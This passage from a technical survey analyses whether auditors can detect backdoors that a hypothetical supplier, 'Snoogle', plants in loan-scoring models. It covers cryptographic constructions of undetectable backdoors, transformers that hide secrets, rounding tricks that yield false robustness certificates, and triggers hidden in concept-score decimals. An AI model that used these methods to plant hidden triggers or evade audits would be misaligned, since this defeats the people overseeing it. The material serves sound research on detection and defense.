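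The construction starts from a function that low-degree polynomials predict badly. The function divides the input into k blocks of ℓ bits, takes the majority bit of each block, and outputs the parity of those bits. A polynomial's correlation with this function is the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. For a polynomial of degree d that outputs only 0 and 1, the correlation is at most (4d/√ℓ)ᵏ. For degree 10 and 30 blocks of 6,401 bits, the bound is below one in a billion. AC0[2] circuits behave much like low-degree polynomials modulo 2, so they can't predict the function either. Chattopadhyay and colleagues proved this bound with AI tools but worked out its applications themselves.

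They use the bound to build a generator that stretches a short seed into a long table of bits that looks random to AC0[2] circuits. The keyed function hashes its input to a position in this table and returns the bit stored there. It can compute that bit without writing out the table. If the table were truly random, the function would behave exactly like a random one unless two queries landed on the same position, and a large enough table makes that unlikely. If an auditor could tell the generator's table from a random one, combining the auditor with the hash would give an AC0[2] circuit that defeats the generator, which is impossible.

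A real auditor with a laptop is far more powerful than an AC0[2] circuit, which can't compute an exact majority vote, the last step of the relearning defense. The keys are also short enough that someone with quasi-polynomial time could try them all. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (Loff, Sherif and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for constant-depth auditors who have no parity gates but can read the function's entire truth table. The functions in that result can be computed in constant depth, but only with more than polynomially many gates, so they are outside AC0.

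### One extra gate

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis consider an auditor who knows the right answers and wants to be certain that a model always gives them, using only tests. They define a certificate for a function f as a set of inputs such that any function in the class that agrees with f on those inputs agrees with f everywhere. For example, if incomes are whole dollars and the class contains only rules of the form "approve if income exceeds t", two tests are enough, one at t and one at t + 1.

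A single extra gate can make certificates exponentially larger. Suppose some TC0 circuit with s gates and a depth of at least 2 computes f, and the supplier may use s + 1 gates and the same depth. The proof constructs a large number of faulty circuits:

1. Choose t of the n inputs. They can show 2ᵗ different patterns, which divide all possible inputs into 2ᵗ separate blocks.
2. For one of these blocks, add a threshold gate that outputs 1 only on that block's pattern.
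3. Connect this gate to the output gate with a weight large enough to override everything else. The circuit now gives one fixed answer throughout the block and the original answer everywhere else.
4. Choose the fixed answer that is wrong on at least half of the block.

Doing this for each block gives 2ᵗ faulty circuits, no two of which are wrong on the same input. Each test can therefore rule out at most one of them, so a certificate needs at least 2ᵗ examples. For t = 60 that is more than a billion billion. If t = n, the only certificate is the full list of possible inputs.

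Some of these functions have small certificates if the supplier is limited to s gates. Given a class of N functions, we can pick an input on which they disagree and keep the smaller group. Repeating this at most log₂ N times leaves a single function, and the inputs picked along the way are its certificate. For TC0 circuits with s gates, log₂ N is polynomial in s and n. Polynomially many tests can therefore certify some function if the supplier has s gates, but certifying the same function takes exponentially many tests if the supplier has s + 1 gates.

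This trick adds two gates to an AC0 circuit, and usually another layer. In NC1 each gate reads only two inputs, so recognizing a t-bit pattern takes about t extra gates.

Even if the auditor accepts up to a polynomial number of wrong answers, certificates are still exponentially large. A guarantee that at most 1% of answers are wrong requires far fewer tests, but for 60-bit inputs it allows more than 10¹⁶ errors.

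The theorem applies only to auditors who rely on examples. The extra gate is the AND trigger from the section on linear models. An auditor who can read the circuit therefore finds a gate with a very large weight on the output and reads the trigger from its inputs.

### Obfuscated circuits and run-time detection

In the run-time game, the trigger is random and the auditor sees the full circuit and a suspicious input. Christiano and colleagues use two cryptographic tools to prove that no efficient auditor can do noticeably better than guessing in this game when the model can be any polynomial-size circuit.

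The first is a pseudorandom function F whose secret key K its owner can "puncture" at a point x*. The punctured key gives the correct value of F everywhere except at x*, where F's value still looks like a coin toss to anyone who has only that key. The tree from 1986 works for this. For 60-bit inputs, the punctured key consists of the 60 seeds that branch off the path from the top of the tree to x*. Every endpoint except x* lies below one of these seeds.

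The second tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell their obfuscated versions apart. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions.

Snoogle makes all n-bit inputs equally likely and uses an obfuscated circuit for F with key K as its honest model. A tax authority could legitimately use such a model, for instance to pick a random half of all filings for inspection. After x* is drawn at random, Snoogle writes a circuit that uses the punctured key to compute F on every other input and returns a stored bit, the opposite of F's value, on x*. Snoogle obfuscates this circuit and delivers it. The delivered model differs from the honest one on one input in 2ⁿ.

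The proof that the auditor can't tell the two cases apart goes through an intermediate circuit:

1. In the honest case, the auditor receives the honest model and a random input. Since x* is also random, nothing changes if this input is x*.
2. Replace the honest model with an obfuscated circuit that uses the punctured key and stores the correct value at x*. This computes the same function as before, so the auditor can't notice the replacement.
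3. Reverse the stored bit, which gives Snoogle's backdoored model. To notice this, the auditor would have to distinguish F's value at x* from its opposite. But to anyone with only the punctured key, both look like coin tosses.

Each step changes the auditor's chance of flagging the input by a negligible amount, so the chance is nearly the same in both cases. Without obfuscation, the auditor would succeed, because x* would be visible in the circuit as a special case.

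It is much less clear whether NC1 circuits can be defended, a question Christiano and colleagues left open in 2024 in terms of Boolean formulas. They knew that relearning would fail if cube roots modulo a product of two large secret primes are hard to compute, and the pseudorandom functions of Ding and colleagues now give further reasons to expect it to fail. But defense doesn't require learnability. The proof for polynomial-size circuits doesn't directly carry over either, because the obfuscated circuits would need logarithmic depth, which the definition of an obfuscator doesn't guarantee.

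### Transformers

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each position and updates these lists in every layer. Components called attention heads move information between positions by taking weighted averages. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis summarize results showing that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate this computation if the number of layers is fixed and the numbers have only about log n bits for an input of n tokens. One pass through such a transformer therefore computes a function in TC0.

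This upper limit does little to help an auditor, since TC0 is already large enough for pseudorandom functions. But it doesn't prove that transformers can compute such functions, because the simulation doesn't work in the other direction. Hardness results for transformers therefore need their own constructions. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) cites one from 2024, in which Draguns and colleagues showed that under cryptographic assumptions a transformer can contain a backdoor that an auditor can't elicit.

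Back de Luca and Fountoulakis adapted their proof to transformers in which each head averages only the positions that match best. The supplier can add one attention head in the last layer and six numbers per position, instead of the extra gate. Four of these numbers record whether a position fits the chosen pattern, contradicts it or doesn't matter. The head uses them to check whether the whole pattern is present, and the other two numbers carry the result to the output. Certifying any function of the original transformer then takes at least 2ᵗ examples.

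They also trained transformers to recognize correct binary additions, with detailed supervision of the intermediate steps. Although nobody had planted any errors, some models that had passed extensive checks without a mistake still made mistakes on a large test set, and these models often failed on different inputs.

Feng and Stiller show that, for auditors who can read the weights, detecting hidden behavior depends heavily on how attention combines information. They ask whether any prompt in a given set makes a model reveal a secret. Suppose only the last layer attends to the whole prompt, using a single head, and every earlier layer attends only to a few neighboring tokens. The final score is then β + A/B, where β is a constant, A and B are sums of contributions from each position, and B is positive. The score is positive exactly when A + βB is positive. This expression is also a sum over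 positions, so the auditor can maximize it almost as in an additive model.

Neighboring windows share tokens, which complicates this, but an algorithm can keep track of the last few tokens as it moves along the prompt. If two local layers each look at three tokens, every contribution depends on five tokens. A vocabulary of 30 symbols gives about 24 million possible five-token windows, which a computer can handle, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵ possible windows.

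The problem becomes hard once two layers attend to the whole prompt, even if each has only one head. Certifying that no prompt leaks is then co-NP-complete, so finding a leaking prompt is NP-complete. The proof doesn't depend on tiny differences in the score, so rounding wouldn't make the task easier. Two heads in a single layer are also enough for hardness, but there the score difference that decides the answer can be exponentially small.

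Feng and Stiller also planted secrets in language models and recorded the responses to all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set. In 30 combinations of secret and model, at least one response revealed the secret. A random sample of 256 responses would have missed every leak in about 41% of these cases.

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can go beyond TC0, because each new token starts another pass through the network. Feng and Stiller build on a 2024 simulation by Merrill and Sabharwal to construct a transformer with fixed weights that reads a circuit's description in its prompt and evaluates the circuit step by step. With enough steps, such a model can run any polynomial-size circuit, including an obfuscated one. The obstacle to run-time detection in general circuits could therefore apply to language models that reason at length, even if it doesn't apply to a single pass.

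## Lipschitz, smooth and monotone models

A designer can restrict how a model's output responds to its input instead of limiting the model's depth or gate types. One restriction caps how fast the output can change, and another fixes the direction in which it can move when an input increases. Both can apply to models of any depth.

### The margin bound

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

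|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

holds for every pair of inputs, where |x − x′| is the ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose the bank approves scores of at least zero and an applicant scores −m. A change of length r raises the score by at most Lr, so the bank still refuses the applicant if r is less than m/L. The number m is the applicant's margin.

In a classifier with several classes, the margin m is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. The guaranteed radius is m/(√2·L), as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. According to *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), this is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from L and the margin alone.

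In Snoogle's linear loan model, if each input is expressed as a fraction of its range, the absolute values of the weights are the largest effects in the table: 6.00, 4.00, 2.00, 5.00, 2.00 and 7.92. For a linear model, L is the length of the weight vector, here about 12.2. The applicant who scores −7.8 therefore can't get a loan through any change shorter than 7.8/12.2, or 0.64. But changing the cents from 0 to 99 covers that input's whole range, a change of length 1, so the bound doesn't exclude Snoogle's trigger. If the bank had required an L of at most 2, the cents could have moved the score by no more than two points.

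The bound works better against the signature backdoor. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, hiding 513 bits in the least significant bits of a photograph changes it by at most √513/255, or about 0.089. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) certifies small color photographs at a radius of 0.141, so a signature hidden this way can't change the model's answer on a photograph with that certificate.

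### Finding the constant

The auditor needs a value for L that is not too low. For a layered network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is such a value. A weight matrix's constant is its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector, and ReLU's constant is 1. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) is an early example of using Lipschitz constants and margins to certify large networks.

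Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can greatly overestimate the network's constant. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, even if no vector is stretched by the full factor of 2 in every layer. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), computing the network's exact constant is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard with two.

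Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove that the exact problem stays hard even when every output weight is 1 and the units have no constants. In that case, L is the length of the longest vector obtained by summing a subset of the units' weight vectors, and deciding whether L reaches a given threshold is NP-complete.

Designers avoid the problem by building networks in which the product is at most 1. For example, training can divide each matrix by its largest singular value, or keep each matrix orthogonal, so that it preserves all lengths. Some methods only penalize departures from orthogonality, which doesn't guarantee the bound. The bank can compute the singular values of the delivered matrices itself, so it doesn't have to trust Snoogle's training method. Murray recommends a method that approaches the largest singular value from above, since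 one that approaches from below could underestimate L.

Certifying an answer then takes one run of the model and a division. To be useful, the certificates need large margins as well as small constants, and training for large margins can reduce accuracy. Standard transformers don't qualify, because attention multiplies inputs by one another and so has no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the usual networks for images.

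The cosine networks from an earlier section have large Lipschitz constants. With 10,000 inputs, 20,000 features and a final weight vector of length 1, the product bound on L is about 1,500, while no score can exceed 141. The guaranteed radius is therefore below 0.1 for every input, in both honest and backdoored networks, which is far smaller than the length of Snoogle's key, 20. The bank can reject such networks for their large constants without learning which ones contain a backdoor.

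### False certificates from rounding

A supplier who controls the weights can also exploit the difference between exact arithmetic and computer arithmetic. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, then canceled the effect with a second constant in the output layer. Neither constant changes L, and in exact arithmetic the scores stay almost the same. But a computer rounds numbers in the millions much more coarsely than small ones, and the rounding errors remain after the constants cancel.

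The alteration lowered the model's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. A formally verified certifier, which assumes exact arithmetic, still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the model classified differently. Similar changes to models for clothing images and for color photographs produced 204 and 370 false certificates. The search found no false certificates for the unaltered models at the standard radii.

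To fix this, Murray bounds the rounding error separately over the whole region around the input and requires a margin large enough to cover it. The new check rejects every certificate that the search refuted. An auditor who reads the weights would presumably also question constants of a million in a digit classifier.

### Stable but wrong

As Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable. If the answer is wrong, it stays wrong throughout the certified region. Snoogle could deliver a model with the score

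max(−0.5, 0.5 − |x − x*|),

which has L = 1. It approves only applications within 0.5 of the secret application x*, and x* itself gets a certificate with a radius of 0.5. With 100 inputs between 0 and 1, fewer than one in 10⁶⁹ of all possible applications are that close to x*. The formula gives x* away, but a bank with only black-box access would never find it.

The Lipschitz bound therefore excludes backdoors that turn an ordinary refusal with a good margin into an approval through a small change. It doesn't exclude a secret list of favored people, or a change that is large in the chosen units but looks harmless to a person, such as changing the cents or abbreviating a street name.

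### Smoothing an untrusted model

A bank can also impose a Lipschitz bound on a model that doesn't have one. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and combines the answers. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proposed this as protection against backdoors. Their version takes a model h whose score lies between −1 and 1 and replaces h(x) with the average score h̃(x), where each input receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. They state that

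|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · |x − y|,

whatever h is. The constant e√2 is about 3.84. Their proof drops a cross term, but a direct calculation confirms the bound and improves the constant to 0.80. The noisy copies of x and y come from two overlapping bell curves, and their total variation distance is at most 0.40|x − y|/σ. Averages of a score between −1 and 1 can differ by at most twice that distance.

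With σ = 0.1 and a smoothed score of −0.8, no change shorter than 0.1 can turn the refusal into an approval. This bound is just large enough to stop the signature trigger in a photograph. Estimating the smoothed score to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 runs of the model, however many inputs it has.

Smoothing can also blur legitimate distinctions. If the true function has Lipschitz constant L and the d inputs are uniformly distributed over some region, the average error grows by at most 2Lσ√d. For inputs between 0 and 1, the true function can vary by at most L√d, so σ = 0.1 might add an error of up to a fifth of that. The smoothness guarantee holds without any assumption about the true function, so the bank can smooth the model and measure the remaining accuracy instead of relying on this estimate.

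Smoothing gives little protection against a trigger much longer than the noise level σ. If Snoogle knows σ, it can lengthen the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an error-correcting code would make the signature recoverable even when noise garbles part of it. More noise would stop the longer trigger but might make the model useless.

In 2024 Goldwasser and colleagues raised a more basic objection. Smoothing gives the right answer at an input x* only if the model is correct on most inputs near x*. A supplier targeting a particular x* can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighborhood. For a picture with 784 pixels and σ = 0.1, the noise has a length of about 2.8, so a ball of radius 3 around x* contains nearly all the noisy copies. If the model is wrong throughout this ball, the smoothed answer is wrong too. The ball contains fewer than one in 10²⁷⁰ of all possible pictures,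 so the corruption has no noticeable effect on accuracy.

This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, which guarantees smoothness everywhere but accuracy only on average. Snoogle still can't sell a short trigger that works for every customer, because the smoothed scores before and after the change must be similar. But it can favor a customer whose application it knows in advance. The 2024 paper's self-correction methods avoid this problem by querying points that are each distributed like an ordinary input, rather than points near x*.

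Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker who only poisons the training data can also defeat smoothing. One response is to smooth training and prediction together, by adding noise to the training data as well as to the input. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) showed that this can give guarantees in principle, but found existing methods of limited use on a subset of handwritten digits. This defense also requires the bank to do the training.

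### Distant inputs with nearly the same output

A Lipschitz bound stops nearby inputs from getting very different outputs. It does nothing about the opposite fault, in which very different inputs get nearly the same output. The statistically undetectable backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues exploits this fault, in networks that meet three conditions:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of independent standard normal numbers, which training never changes. It compresses n inputs into a much smaller number m.
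2. The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz: they neither stretch nor shrink any distance by more than fixed factors.
3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The third condition is essential because, if inputs could be any real numbers, anybody could find a change to the input that A maps to zero by solving m equations in n unknowns.

To plant the backdoor, Snoogle picks a secret vector z of n random signs, each +1 or −1. For every row of A, it picks a tiny number and draws the row from the normal distribution, conditioned on the row's product with z equaling that number. Snoogle does the rest of the training honestly. A customer adds z to the input, which changes every value by 1 but leaves the first layer's output almost the same. The Lipschitz bound on the later layers keeps the final output almost the same too.

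With n = 10,000 and m = 100, adding a vector of random signs would change each first-layer output by about 100. Adding z changes it by at most a constant times √n/2^(n/m), which is about 10⁻²⁸. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits, so rounding would hide most of this difference.

The alteration is hard to notice because honest matrices also map some sign vectors to outputs this small. Each sign vector has only a tiny chance of producing such outputs, but there are 2ⁿ sign vectors. Snoogle's procedure generates each matrix with probability proportional to its probability under honest sampling times the number of sign vectors it maps to such small outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number is nearly the same for almost all honest matrices, so the altered and honest distributions are nearly identical.

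The efficient test that detects a trace of the planting sums the squares of A's entries. Snoogle's rows have almost no length along z, so this sum is lower by about m on average. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the sum is about a million with a typical spread of 1,400, and the planting lowers it by 100. An auditor using this test would guess right about 51.4% of the time.

Finding a vector like z is much harder than verifying one. If lattice problems are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can find a nonzero vector of bounded whole numbers for which every first-layer output is below 1/mᵋ, for any fixed ε > 0. The second half of the bi-Lipschitz condition extends this result to the whole network because it prevents the later layers from bringing distant points close together. Any two inputs with nearly the same final output must therefore already be close after the first layer. The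 proof that outsiders can't find the backdoor thus depends partly on the later layers being bi-Lipschitz.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the backdoor's strength as the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the difference that z produces. Ignoring constants and small powers of m, their theorem guarantees a strength of

2^(n/m) · αᵈ / (√(nm) · γ^(d−1))

for a network of depth d. Here γ limits how unevenly each later matrix stretches different directions. The units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative sums by a small factor α instead of replacing them with zero. With n = 10,000, m = 100, γ = 1 and the common choice α = 0.01, the guaranteed strength is about 10¹⁷ at depth 5. At depth 14 it falls below 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing, although the backdoor might still work.

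Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small demonstration with Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 pictures of clothing with 784 pixels each. Their network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that should be similar for similar items. A linear classifier reading the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. In one example, adding a scaled-up z to a picture of an ankle boot changed the embedding much less than switching to another ankle boot picture did. They first had to make the pictures grayer to keep the altered pixels in range, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%.

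The demonstration is well outside the range where the theorem is useful. With m = 256 and n = 784, the guaranteed strength is below 1, and √(m/n) is 0.57. An auditor could guess right about 58% of the time just by adding up the squared entries. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the actual total variation distance for future work.

In separate tests on single matrices with n = 100, the secret vector gave outputs of around 10⁻¹⁰, while three simple search methods got no lower than 0.03. The theorem does not guarantee that outputs this small can be hidden from an auditor with unlimited time, but according to the paper, efficient auditors would plausibly still miss them.

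The second condition also limits where the result applies. A classifier with ten classes usually isn't bi-Lipschitz, because it has to compress its data again in a later layer. The demonstration therefore uses embeddings. The backdoor matters most for systems that compare embeddings, for example to recognize duplicates, because Snoogle could make an altered record match the original. The backdoor doesn't by itself turn a refusal into an approval. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest that a company could use it benignly, by revealing z to prove that it trained the model, since nobody else could have found z.

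### Monotone models

A model is monotone if raising an input never lowers the score. Inputs that count against an applicant, such as debt, enter with their signs reversed. A circuit without NOT gates is monotone, and so is a network with nonnegative weights and nondecreasing activation functions. An auditor can check either condition by reading the model.

Monotonicity makes it trivial to check whether a model accepts or rejects everything in a box, meaning the set of inputs whose features each lie between a lower and an upper limit. No input in the box can score higher than the corner where every feature is at its upper limit, so if the model rejects that corner, it rejects the whole box, however large or complicated the model is. Similarly, if it accepts the corner where every feature is at its lower limit, it accepts the whole box.

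Snoogle's linear loan model is monotone once the signs of debt, missed payments and the whole-dollar amount are reversed. Suppose the bank wants to refuse anyone who has no job or income, owes at least $60,000, has missed at least five payments and asks for $45,000 or more. Because the model is monotone, the highest-scoring applicant in this group is the one exactly at these limits who asks for $45,000.99. The model scores this applicant 0.12 and approves the loan, so a single query reveals the cents trigger. The bank doesn't need to know the weights or suspect the cents, but it must know that the model is monotone and which applicants the model should refuse.

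A monotone model also can't approve a bad applicant without approving all better ones. Suppose an applicant has answered no to 30 of 60 questions and would need at least ten more favorable answers for an honest approval. If Snoogle's model approves this applicant, it must also wrongly approve at least 23 million other combinations of answers. These are only about one in 50 billion of all combinations, so random tests would probably miss them.

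Testing can't certify every small monotone model. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis cite a proof by Servedio that some monotone circuits of polynomial size need exponentially many examples to certify. Suppose the bank asks 30 pairs of questions and approves anyone who answers both questions in at least one pair favorably. An applicant with exactly one favorable answer in each pair is refused, but any further favorable answer would complete a pair. Snoogle can therefore add an AND gate that approves this applicant without changing any other decision, and the circuit remains monotone. There are 2³⁰ such applicants, about a billion, and the bank would have to test every one to rule out such exceptions. With 60 pairs, there are 2⁶⁰. Each exception does limited harm, however, because it helps only someone who was one favorable answer short of approval.

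Relearning doesn't work for monotone functions in general either. If two applicants each have exactly 30 favorable answers out of 60, but not the same 30, each does better than the other on at least one question. A monotone function can therefore approve any combination of such applicants, so the VC dimension is at least 10¹⁷. No learner could collect enough examples to handle every distribution of inputs.

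Small monotone circuits form a much smaller class, but Snoogle can defeat the restriction by how it encodes the inputs. Many models use one column for "owns a home" and another for "does not own a home". With both columns for every question, a circuit never needs a NOT gate, because it can read the opposite column instead. Any small circuit, including the hash check and circuits for pseudorandom functions, then has a monotone version of about the same size. The bank learns nothing from the top corner, because that input describes an applicant who both owns and does not own a home. To prevent this, the bank must insist that each question appear only once, with a direction fixed in advance, but some inputs, such as a postcode, have no natural direction.

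## Models built to be interpretable

Lipschitz bounds and monotonicity restrict a whole model, but a designer could instead leave most of the model unrestricted and make only its final step readable. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a well-known design of this kind. A network g turns an input x into scores for named concepts, such as "bone spurs" in a knee X-ray. A second, usually much simpler function f computes the prediction, such as the severity of arthritis, from those scores. The output is f(g(x)), so it depends on the input only through the concept scores.

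Suppose Snoogle's loan model reads scanned payslips and bank statements, which contain too many pixels to audit one by one. It scores ten concepts between 0 and 1, including "steady income" and "recent missed payment", and a linear layer adds up the weighted scores. The auditor can run the worst-case calculation for linear models on these ten weights, each of which has a plain meaning. If every score is 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 combinations, and the auditor can list the decision for each. A loan officer who spots a wrong score can also correct it and get a new decision. Researchers call this correction an intervention.

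This audit assumes that each score carries only the information its name suggests. Any extra information is called leakage.

### What the decimals can carry

Suppose a network with no hidden behavior scores an applicant 0.87 for "steady income". Snoogle's network rounds this score to two decimals, then uses the third decimal to record whether the scan contains a trigger, such as a pattern of faint dots in the margin.

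| Steady income | Trigger in scan | Score | Score rounded to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.870 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0.871 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.120 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.121 | No |

The concept is as accurate as before, and nobody would question a score of 0.871. If f is a network with about 200 ReLU units, it can compute a zigzag function that picks out the third decimal place and approve everyone whose score has a 1 there.

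A linear layer can't do this, because even with a weight of 3, the third decimal moves the loan score by only 0.003. But Snoogle can shift many concept scores slightly instead. Suppose there are 40 concepts with weights of 0.5 or −0.5, and without the trigger their scores are all close to 0.2 or 0.8. When the trigger is present, the network moves every concept score by 0.1 in the applicant's favor. No concept score crosses 0.5, so every concept still gets the right yes/no answer, but the loan score rises by 40 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2 points. This works even if the bank trained the linear layer itself.

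A standard 32-bit number has about 8.4 million possible values between 0.5 and 1, so a concept score that means "yes" can carry another 23 bits of information. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace this extra capacity problem to the training objective, which rewards each score for predicting its concept but never penalizes it for carrying anything else. They note that in the worst case, a single score could encode the entire input.

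### Leakage without an attacker

Ordinary training also produces leakage. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using only one of ten concepts at a time. Predictions from a concept's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades. When g and f were trained together, the error was only 0.44 to 0.50, so the single score must have carried information beyond the concept itself. Training them separately, with f learning from the true concepts, gave errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about the same as predicting from the true values.

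Information can leak even if g learns its concepts before anyone chooses the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained g to recognize two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s. They then trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using only g's scores for these two concepts. The correct answer for both concepts was always "no", so f should have done no better than guessing, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores depend on how far each image is from what g would classify as a 4 or a 5, and this distance contains information about the other digits.

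Mahinpei and colleagues also built a task in which the answer is yes if at least two of three independent numbers are positive. Knowing the signs of only two numbers allows at most 75% accuracy. A model with concepts for only those two signs exceeded 90%, because training g and f together had encoded information about the third number in the two scores.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains how such a code can arise. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so these concepts can't distinguish them. But g can score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and do the opposite for dogs, and f can then tell them apart by comparing the two scores. In the paper's experiments on photographs of 200 bird species, one model predicted the right species 82.1% of the time but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1% of the photographs. Correcting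 its concepts made its predictions worse, because the corrections erased the leaked information.

### Narrower channels and side channels

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches f. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested models on data whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer. Models with unrounded ("soft") scores were still highly accurate, while the accuracy of those with rounded ("hard") scores fell to about 50%, as it should.

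Hard concepts can still leak information if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced meaningful concepts with random yes/no questions about an image's pixels. With one question, f could tell odd digits from even ones with 56% accuracy. With 100 questions, accuracy rose to 78%, or 92% when the concepts were soft scores. An auditor can list every combination of ten hard concepts, but not the roughly 5 × 10³³ combinations of the 112 bird concepts.

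Hard concepts also tend to reduce accuracy, partly because g usually predicts each concept independently and may predict both fur and scales for the same animal. Havasi and colleagues reduced this problem by predicting the concepts in sequence, using the earlier predictions to make each new one. On the bird photographs, their model took about five times as long to train as a soft model.

A hierarchy can also limit leakage. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces a single bottleneck with a tree of m smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. In a single bottleneck, random concepts can preserve the boundaries between classes once their number is proportional to the dimension of the image's internal representation. The tree needs about m times as many to do this, so a fixed number of irrelevant concepts can leak less information.

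Almudévar and colleagues keep soft scores but limit the information they can carry. For a yes/no concept, they train g to output 3 for yes and −3 for no, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to hide small deviations. Training minimizes the average of a penalty that grows with the square of each deviation. Outputting 3 instead of −3 incurs a penalty of 18, but if this happens on only one input in 2⁶⁰, it adds less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ to the average. The method therefore discourages frequent leakage but has almost no effect on a rare trigger.

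Other designs give f additional, unnamed inputs, called a side channel, so that g no longer has to encode missing information in the concepts. Havasi and colleagues found that this restored the accuracy lost to an incomplete list of concepts, and that interventions still worked. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), however, describes side channels as sacrificing both interpretability and the ability to intervene. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) shows that randomly switching off parts of the side channel during training can reduce a model's reliance on it. For a bank worried about Snoogle, though, the side channel is an obvious place to hide a trigger, since one unnamed bit is enough to force an approval.

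### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the correct answer, c the true concepts and ĉ the model's scores. H measures uncertainty, so the formula gives the amount that the scores still reveal about the answer to someone who already knows the true concepts. To estimate it, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts alone and another on the concepts and scores together. On synthetic data, the estimates generally rose and fell with the actual leakage. But they depended on the type of classifier and were sometimes negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

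A more direct test is to shuffle the concept labels, so that the names mean nothing, and check whether the model can still do its task. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that shuffling reduced the accuracy of hard models to about chance, while a model that learns its concepts without human labels remained almost as accurate as before.

A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found that one scored almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

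*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) proposes measuring how often a model's prediction stays the same when its side channel is removed. If the prediction never changes on a sample of 10,000 inputs, a standard inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the side channel affects at most 1.2% of new cases. The 3/m rule from the first section lowers this bound to 0.03%, which is still far more than one in 2⁶⁰.

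All these measures describe typical inputs. A network that leaks only when it sees a trigger would pass every one of them.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Training can reduce leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used a penalty that lowered one measure of it by 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers shouldn't try to eliminate leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage has to ignore useful information. The paper calls leakage "benign" if the extra information covers what the concepts miss and stays separate from the parts of the model that an intervention changes. Designers can encourage benign leakage by also training the model to answer correctly when every concept is set to its true value.

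Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on bird photographs with only 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed inputs. The model was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model with little or no leakage. The two models also appeared to use the concepts in much the same way. For each species, they shared an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights. Two low-leakage models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, while a leaky model without the extra training shared only 2.0 with the low-leakage model.

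This is a good argument for tolerating leakage when the goal is an accurate model that people can usually correct, but a much weaker one when the goal is to detect hidden behavior. The five largest weights show little about how the other inputs might affect the output on a rare photograph, and a trigger could be hidden in any of 500 places in the side channel.

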